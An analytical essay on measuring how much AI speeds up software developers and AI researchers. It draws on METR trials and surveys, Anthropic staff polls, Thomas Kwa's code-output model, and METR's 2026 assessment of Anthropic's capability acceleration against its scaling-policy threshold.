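METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
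| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

AI seems to have gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, although both later intervals include a possible slowdown.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

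A trial can miss most of the speedup from AI if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but only two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a 2.8x speedup. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, a trial of the other eight would show no speedup.

Agents also make time harder to record, because developers often start one and then work on something else while they wait. METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much higher. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) roughly adjusts an overall speedup of about 6% for missing tasks and developers, which raises it to about 20%. The adjustment relies on guesses about untimed work, using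 values that deliberately lean toward high speedups.

METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would also stop them from holding work back, but it would deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade some of them to take part.

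### Speed on old work, speed on new work, and value

Even a trial without these problems would measure time saved on a particular set of tasks, and AI changes which tasks people choose. In a May note, METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI lets people do the work they would have done before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more value they produce in the same time once they can change what they work on. This last measure is closest to labor uplift, which also compares everything people achieve.

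For the first two measures, let t be the hours a task takes without AI and u the hours it takes with AI. Let x be how many times someone does the task in a typical period before AI, and y how many times they do it afterward. Adding up over all tasks, METR defines

uplift on old tasks = Σ(t × x) / Σ(u × x)

uplift on new tasks = Σ(t × y) / Σ(u × y).

In one of METR's examples, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half on code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The original day's work now takes 4.8 hours, an uplift of 1.67x. If the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, they produce four documents and four code changes, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, an uplift of 3x on the new tasks. If the value of the work is the square root of the product of the two quantities,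 as METR supposes, value rises by a factor of about 2.2.

The table repeats the calculation for other coding speeds.

| Speedup in coding | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.7x | 2.2x | 3x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 5.5x |
| 100x | 2x | 10x | 51x |

Uplift on old tasks follows Amdahl's law, so in this example it can't exceed 2x, while uplift on new tasks has no upper limit. The gap between the two widens as AI improves, and it exists only because people can substitute one kind of work for another. If every document required exactly one code change, the engineer would keep doing both in the same proportions, and all three measures would be equal.

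METR shows that value uplift lies between the other two if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose the most valuable mix of work. Its first trial suggests that people may not know how much AI helps. If they move toward work where AI only seems to help, they could gain less value than the uplift on their old tasks implies.

### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. Median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

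METR expected the figure for speed to be higher than the figure for value, because people use AI for work that they would otherwise skip. Suppose someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helped with nothing else, the same week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without it. But if the website is barely worth four hours of their time, AI has hardly increased the value of the week's work. METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks", and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

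METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven staff members' work with coding agents. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x on tasks where they used AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on true uplift because they include Cadillac tasks and leave out the parts of the day when people worked without AI.

Two of the survey's value questions resemble serial and parallel labor uplift. The serial one asked how long respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The parallel one asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire. Answers to the parallel question should be larger, since copies have to coordinate, but METR found no clear sign that they were. Many respondents may have been giving a general impression of how much AI helps, regardless of the exact question.

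Other evidence also suggests that the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have given that trial too much weight.

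The median respondent also estimated a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. Both results can be right because the survey covered different people and a wider range of work, but respondents' memories are weak evidence for such a small gain.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic surveys its staff partly to judge whether a model speeds up AI research enough to require stronger safeguards. In the survey reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), 16 technical staff estimated their productivity gains at 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. As multipliers, these are 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.5x and a median of 2x. The single answer of 700% adds 44 percentage points to the mean, so the median is the better summary. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of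 AI and found larger gains.

In the same survey, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, either immediately or after three months of work on the tools around it. Five people thought so. When Anthropic contacted them, all five either had been thinking of an easier standard or were more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check on the productivity estimates.

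METR reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic used this survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

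For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were than they would be with no AI. METR describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic estimated that this gain less than doubled the overall pace of AI progress, because research also needs compute. Anthropic had also followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

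### What a true 4x would imply

In his response for Redwood Research, Greenblatt worked out what would follow if 4x were a true serial uplift. He guesses that, for moderate changes,

software progress multiplier = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45.

With no extra compute, a labor uplift of 4x makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall multiplier is about 1.75x, close to the 2x that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. If he came to believe the 4x figure, his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3, mostly because it would mean AI was already more advanced than he had thought.

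Greenblatt considered a true 4x very unlikely. His low-confidence guess was 1.55x, which gives an overall multiplier of about 1.2x. In February 2026, two months before Anthropic released the Mythos figures, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. If Amodei meant overall progress, Greenblatt's formula implies a labor uplift of about 1.5x.

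The pace of progress at the time doesn't establish how much AI sped up research. Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the trend. But Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the advances it could identify to human research. Mythos Preview also couldn't have contributed much to a trend that ended with its own release.

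Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree more sharply about larger uplifts. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it had observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3x, and he understands that the AI Futures Model would require about 8x. The required uplift depends heavily on the exponent for labor, which Greenblatt thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

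| Exponent on labor uplift | Overall multiplier at 1.55x | Overall multiplier at 4x | Labor uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.2x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.2x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Anthropic's 40x would require an exponent of about 0.25, which is outside this range. On Greenblatt's more charitable interpretation, Anthropic expects progress to double when a survey that mostly records impressions reaches 40x. In that case the 4x isn't a labor uplift either, so it doesn't belong in the formula.

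Greenblatt and METR both think it would be a mistake to ignore staff surveys, since a survey can cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than from a representative sample. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased about the gains. Greenblatt welcomed the further details of the Mythos survey that Anthropic later published in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

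Even if individual answers were accurate, their average wouldn't equal the whole company's speedup, because slower steps such as code review would still limit the company's progress.

### Getting from a timed task to labor uplift

A trial can measure the speedup on given tasks (s in Amdahl's law) for one set of tools and one kind of worker. Converting that speedup into labor uplift also requires knowing how workers divided their time before AI and how that has changed.

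Broad task categories can hide the change. METR gives the example of Tamkin and McCrory, who estimated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up 11% of wage-weighted work, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. But someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph has picked a piece of translation that it does well. A fivefold speedup on such requests doesn't mean that all of a translator's former work goes five times faster. Timing a few tasks in each category of Anthropic's automation index and applying the result to the whole category would create the same problem.

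Survey answers need two corrections, one for misjudged speed and one for changes in which work people do. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. In its 2026 survey, the median gains in value were about half to two-thirds of the median gain in speed. Applying both corrections to Anthropic's 4x figure gives a labor uplift of about 1.3x to 1.8x, a range that includes Greenblatt's guess. However, the corrections come from other people using other tools, and nobody knows whether people misjudge large speedups by the same factor as small ones.

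The corrections make a large difference to forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's simple method for predicting automated coding, lowering the estimate of present uplift from 4x to between 1.3x and 1.8x delays the predicted date by 10 to 17 months. The corrections may matter even more for later surveys, since Anthropic's staff were reporting 12x by autumn 2026.

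## Thomas Kwa's estimate of researcher speedup from Anthropic's code output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa estimated labor uplift from Anthropic's code output, which can be measured without asking people, as surveys do, to imagine how they would have worked without AI. Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using this figure, Kwa concluded that AI coding agents alone were probably making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5x.

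Kwa estimates researcher speedup from how much more code people produce, how much of their time they spent coding before AI, and how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

### From eight times the code to 2.8x

Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas function. Let f be the fraction of time researchers spent coding before AI, M the factor by which their code output has risen, and U their labor uplift. If AI speeds up nothing except coding,

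U = M^f.

Kwa sets f at 0.5, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. The uplift is then √8, or 2.83x.

Kwa keeps f, the share of researchers' time that coding took up before AI, at 0.5 throughout and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift is 2x if f is one-third and 4x if it is two-thirds.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters at 8x

The CES version lets researchers change how they spend their time. Let s be how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Researchers move time from one to the other until an extra hour is equally valuable in both. Coding then takes up a fraction

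p = f × s^(σ−1) / [f × s^(σ−1) + 1 − f]

of their time. Code output changes with both the speed of coding and the time people spend on it, so M = s × p/f. The value of everything researchers produce rises by

U = [f × s^(σ−1) + 1 − f]^(1/(σ−1)).

The expression in brackets is also the denominator of p. Substituting p into M therefore gives

M = s^σ / U^(σ−1).

Anthropic hasn't published s, but it has published M. For each value of σ, Kwa can find the coding speedup that would produce eight times as much code and use it to calculate the uplift.

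| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time then spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

A higher σ has two opposite effects on the uplift. It makes extra code more valuable, which raises U. But it also means that researchers moved more of their time into coding, so AI needn't have sped up each hour as much to produce the same eightfold increase, and this lowers U. Near σ = 1,

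change in ln U ≈ f(1 − f) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

The squared term comes from the greater value of code, and the other term comes from the smaller speedup. They cancel when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4. The estimate is robust because 8 is close to 7.4, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence.

The eightfold increase also provides some evidence about σ. If code and other work were strict complements, Amdahl's law would limit researchers to doubling their output of each, however fast coding became. An eightfold increase would then be impossible, provided people write only the code their research needs. Kwa also rejects a σ of 0.3, because it would imply that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible. He thinks σ is at least 0.5, which is compatible with Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61.

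Kwa prefers to estimate uplift from code output rather than from the speedup on individual coding tasks. People who find extra code useful will spend more time producing it, so output reflects the code's value as well as the speed of writing it. An eightfold speedup on coding tasks would imply an uplift of 2.2x at σ = 0.5 and 4.5x at σ = 2. Knowing that output rose eightfold narrows the range to between 2.75x and 2.91x.

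### How much of the new code counts

This estimate assumes that a line of code from 2026 is equal to a line from 2024. Anthropic rejects that assumption and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa looked at ten developers from METR's first trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for his rough central figure of 1.83x would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1x.

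Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and later eight times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't seem much wordier. This is a good argument about the growth from 2.5 to 8, but it doesn't cover earlier growth. If the first 2.5-fold increase were entirely padding, the remaining 3.2-fold increase would give an uplift of 1.8x. Kwa also concedes that researchers may stop reading code once they can produce it very quickly, which could make the code even longer.

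Other code does something new but isn't worth much, like METR's Cadillac tasks. Kwa's colleagues have built a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a whole project's statistics for one check. The CES function already allows for some of this, because extra code loses value quickly when σ is low. Kwa also suggests a lower bound on the value of such code. If AI makes someone 25 times faster at a side project, an hour on it produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. Someone who chooses that over an hour of writing core code by hand must think the 25 hours' worth of side project is at least as valuable, so each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an hour of core coding. This bound is very low, and it assumes people choose sensibly.

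Researchers may spend too much of their time on code, since writing it with agents can be more fun than planning an experiment. Kwa expects this problem to grow as the speedup does. The problem also weakens the case against strict complementarity, in which researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. They could still write eight times as much code under that assumption if at least three-quarters of it were surplus, and their uplift would then be at most 2x.

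AI also speeds up some kinds of code more than others. Kwa divides coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each kind took up half of coding time before AI, producing eight times as many lines requires writing low-stakes code 23 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Low-stakes code then makes up about three-quarters of all lines, the value of the code rises 6.2-fold instead of eightfold, and the uplift is 2.5x. Other plausible divisions of coding time give between 2.3x and 2.7x. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers this range to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

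The count may also include the wrong people. It covers anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely to have mattered much. Some contributors work on products, and if AI helps them more than it helps researchers, the uplift in research is lower than the company-wide average.

Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with reading, planning, analysis or anything else outside coding, which makes his estimate too low. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.2x.

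### Rush's objection

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, a coauthor of METR's first trial, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times wordier and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, "and then the argument falls apart". The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which employees the count covers.

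Rush's objection is strong because his two corrections multiply. Each is moderate, and Kwa accepts that both problems could be real, but together they remove about two-thirds of the code. Kwa replies that the speedup falls below 2x only if one or more of these problems has a very large effect and AI helps little outside coding. Rush's moderate corrections already bring it down to 1.6x, though his example leaves out AI's help outside coding. Adding a 1.3x speedup on that other work raises the result to about 1.8x, still below 2x.

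If coding took up half of the old working day, the uplift could therefore be between about 1.6x and 3.2x. Kwa's 2.5x is a reasonable central estimate, but he is too confident that the figure exceeds 2x, particularly since f is a guess. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty with data it already has. For example, it could take samples of old and new code, have AI delete every unnecessary line, and compare how much is left.

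### From labor uplift to faster research

Kwa converts his estimate into research speed using Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experiment compute. With no extra compute, a labor uplift of 2.83x gives a research speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77x. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x gives 1.66x, and Rush's 1.6x gives 1.3x.

Kwa calculates that a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5x. He compares this with Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of overall progress, but the formula gives only the software progress multiplier. Once larger training runs are included, as in Greenblatt's own calculation, an uplift of 2.83x speeds up overall progress by only about 1.5x. Kwa's estimate therefore fits Anthropic's statement that it was well short of a doubling even better than he suggests.

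Kwa doesn't find the result reassuring, because compute is growing too. Compute has been tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year before counting any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labor uplift reached 3.5x, research input would be 5.1 times larger. Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration due to AI, so on Kwa's reading the company would only just have reached it. Progress would speed up by less than 5.1 times, because some of the additional input would be needed to solve harder problems.

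### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic soon published a much larger number. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company told investors that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. With this number, Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speedup of √45, or about 6.7x.

The two counts may not be comparable. The eightfold figure counts lines merged into Anthropic's codebase, while the filing refers to code "contributions" without defining them, as Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. The filing also doesn't disclose how much of the code reaches production without human changes. It divides by the number of engineers, whereas the earlier count divided by everyone who had contributed code in the past year. The counts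 also use different baselines, but this hardly matters because code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024.

Such definitions can change the numbers a great deal. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI writes about 50% of merged code but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that someone runs once. A count that includes such scripts could therefore rise much faster than a count of merged lines. The filing describes code contributed to the company's codebase, which suggests that its count excludes most of these scripts, but the wording is ambiguous.

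The size of the jump is another reason for caution. Code per person grew by a factor of 3.2 over the previous two quarters, and at that rate it would have reached about 14 times its old level in the third quarter. Anthropic may have started using far more agents or changed how it counts code. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) claims 45 times higher productivity in its headline, but it also reports Anthropic's caveat that the figure measures the volume of code and not an equal gain in productivity.

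Even if the counts are comparable, the uplift at M = 45 is about 40 times as sensitive to small changes in the elasticity σ as it was at M = 8. This is because the value of extra code now far outweighs the effect of a smaller coding speedup. The table uses Kwa's equations with f = 0.5, and two of its rows divide the increase in code by three, in line with Rush's corrections.

| Increase in useful code | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
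|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7x (8x, corrected) | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| 8x | 2.7x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
| 15x (45x, corrected) | 3.2x | 3.9x | 4.7x |
| 45x | 3.7x | 6.7x | 12x |

Without corrections, the estimate ranges from 3.7x to 12x, which includes Cotra's 10x. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress would be 2 to 4 times as fast as without AI. Rush's corrections lower the Cobb-Douglas estimate to 3.9x. They may be too small for the later figure, because a company that runs many more agents probably also produces a higher proportion of unneeded code.

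The equations also imply that the share of time researchers spend coding depends heavily on σ. For researchers to produce 45 times as much code, coding would have to be about 550 times faster and take up 4% of their time if σ = 0.5, or 23 times faster and take up 96% if σ = 2. Kwa suggested narrowing down σ by measuring how Anthropic's staff divide their time. Knowing σ more precisely would have changed his estimate by only a few percent at eight times the code, but it could change the answer by a factor of three at 45 times.

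## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic: from capability growth back to research labor

Task shares, surveys and code counts measure the work that goes into AI research, and estimating the pace of AI progress from them takes several assumptions. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, instead starts with how fast the company's models improve. Inferring labor uplift from that pace requires the same assumptions in reverse.

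The assessment took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on records and on what researchers said.

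METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

### How the capability index works

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score is

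1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D is expected to score 50%. A model can therefore get the same C by doing very well on an easy benchmark or moderately well on a hard one.

METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9x, Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months would have taken about 23 months at the old pace.

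Comparing growth rates this way only makes sense if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. This is hard to ensure near the top, because the strongest models now get nearly full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. By the formula above, going from 97% to 99% on a benchmark counts for as much as going from 50% to 75%, so a few badly written questions could change the measured pace.

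### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x

Other reasonable analyses of the same kind of data gave METR estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4x, or about 17 months of progress in 12. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offers for the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so that the 1.9x overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make the 1.4x misleading. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

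The result also depends on models that Anthropic never released. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes one that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. METR dated such models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument hard to defend, and they also raised the estimate from the 1.7x that Anthropic had reported in an earlier system card.

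Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates would fit that forecast, but METR's main estimate is well above it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The part of the argument that readers can follow works by elimination. Capability growth comes from training compute and from better software, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This deals with an obvious alternative, since Anthropic could afford to expand quickly. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, as Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

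Ruling out training compute leaves better software as the explanation, but AI may not have been what improved it. Anthropic might have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or had a run of good ideas. METR had evidence about these possibilities, including Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and detailed metrics from each stage of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version, says the redactions included the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

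The 80% and the 1.9x also cover different periods. The 1.9x is an average since October 2025, while the 80% applies to the acceleration now, because METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the 80% applied to the whole period, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR says the material it saw but couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the index and its variants, but they have to take METR's word for the 80% and for its finding, which Lorica highlights, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

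Mowshowitz infers, probably correctly, that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers might therefore still have disagreed a good deal if everything had been published. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

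### From overall progress to software progress

Cotra used METR's result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. The first step is to separate software from training compute. Let m be the overall capability multiplier, q the share of past progress that came from software, and s the software progress multiplier. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate,

m = (1 − q) + q × s, so s = 1 + (m − 1)/q.

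Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, contains an example. In a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, it grows 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so s is 3.

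If software accounted for two-thirds of past progress, as Greenblatt assumes, s is 2.5. Cotra gives a range of 2.5x to 3x, then widens it to 2x to 3x because METR's estimates of the speedup and of AI's share in it are both uncertain.

### From software progress to labor

Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labor. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes a labor uplift of 4x to 9x.

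The table starts from an overall multiplier of 2x, with software responsible for half of past progress, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Software progress multiplier | Labor uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 9x |
| Software caused two-thirds of past progress | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| AI caused 80% of the doubling | 2.6x | 6.8x |
| Overall progress is 1.4x as fast | 1.8x | 3.2x |
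| Overall progress is 2.8x as fast | 4.6x | 21x |
| Experiment compute is twice what the old trend would have given | 3x | 4.5x |
| Labor has a weight of 0.7 | 3x | 4.8x |
| Labor has a weight of 0.3 | 3x | 39x |
| Labor and compute have an elasticity of 0.71 | 3x | 22x |

The weight on labor has the largest effect, and METR's assessment gives no public evidence about it. The elasticity, which Cotra's square-root rule sets at 1, matters nearly as much.

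METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company could keep its training runs on trend while giving researchers far more chips for experiments. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion, and the public assessment does not verify the allocation. If researchers had twice the expected experiment compute, the required uplift would be halved.

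Several moderate changes to the assumptions can together lower the estimate substantially. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, AI caused 80% of the increase, software made up two-thirds of past progress, and labor has a weight of 0.7, the required uplift is about 1.8x, below even Kwa's 2.5x. Each of these values is plausible, but I wouldn't choose all four at once.

### Harder problems and the 10x

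Anthropic's researchers now face harder problems than before, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The calculation so far leaves this out. Cotra reasons that hiring and growing compute used to offset the rising difficulty, which kept progress steady. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to sustain faster progress. Cotra guesses that after several months of acceleration the required uplift is about 10x rather than 4x to 9x, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

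This correction is necessary because METR compares Anthropic with its own past, while labor uplift compares people with and without AI on today's problems.

The size of the correction can be worked out from the equation for software progress used earlier. Let X be how many times more efficient software has become than it would have been at the old pace, and let β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. With equal weights on labor and compute,

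labor uplift = s² × X^(2β).

The table uses the AI Futures Model's original β of 0.315 and assumes that software efficiency used to triple every year.

| Software progress multiplier | At the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 4.8x | 5.7x | 8x |
| 2.5x | 6.3x | 8.1x | 10.5x | 18x |
| 3x | 9x | 13x | 18x | 36x |

Cotra's 10x corresponds to a software multiplier of 2.5x sustained for about six months. If β were twice as high, the same six months would require 18x. It also matters a great deal when the acceleration began. METR's view that other factors contributed more in late 2025 supports Cotra's estimate, because it suggests that AI hasn't been the main cause for the full year.

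Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which is sooner than the AI 2027 team forecasts. The table is a reason for caution, because labor uplift must nearly triple every year just to keep software progress at 2.5 times its old rate, and must grow eightfold if β is twice as high. Better models may well provide that much, but progress accelerates further only if uplift grows faster still, so a rising uplift can be a sign that AI is just sustaining the new pace.

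### The 12x that staff report

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the 10x figure, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

It isn't clear that staff were reporting a true labor uplift. Applying the same corrections as for the 4x from Anthropic's earlier survey, for misjudged speed and for changes in which work people do, reduces the 12x to between 4x and 5.3x. The corrections are just as uncertain here, but they are large enough that the corrected figure no longer agrees with Cotra's estimate.

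METR's index can do little to settle how large the true uplift is. After six months of acceleration, an uplift of 12x would make overall progress about 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as before, depending on whether software caused half or two-thirds of past progress. An uplift of 4x to 5.3x would make it 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Both results are within the range that METR says wouldn't surprise it. The agreement between 10x and 12x is therefore weak evidence for either number, particularly since Cotra's estimate could easily have been 5x or 20x.

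### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The distinction between labor uplift and overall progress matters in practice because Anthropic's policy recommends much stronger safeguards once AI dramatically accelerates AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic described this threshold as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The policy version that took effect in July 2026 defines it in more detail.

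Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which overall AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

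According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. With Cotra's equal weights, a 2x labor uplift makes software progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

METR's 1.9x is close to the threshold but doesn't clearly meet it. The baseline is the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires comparison with the fastest sustained period. If progress in that period was 20% faster than the average, 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x. Cotra nevertheless read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

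### From "not yet" to "met"

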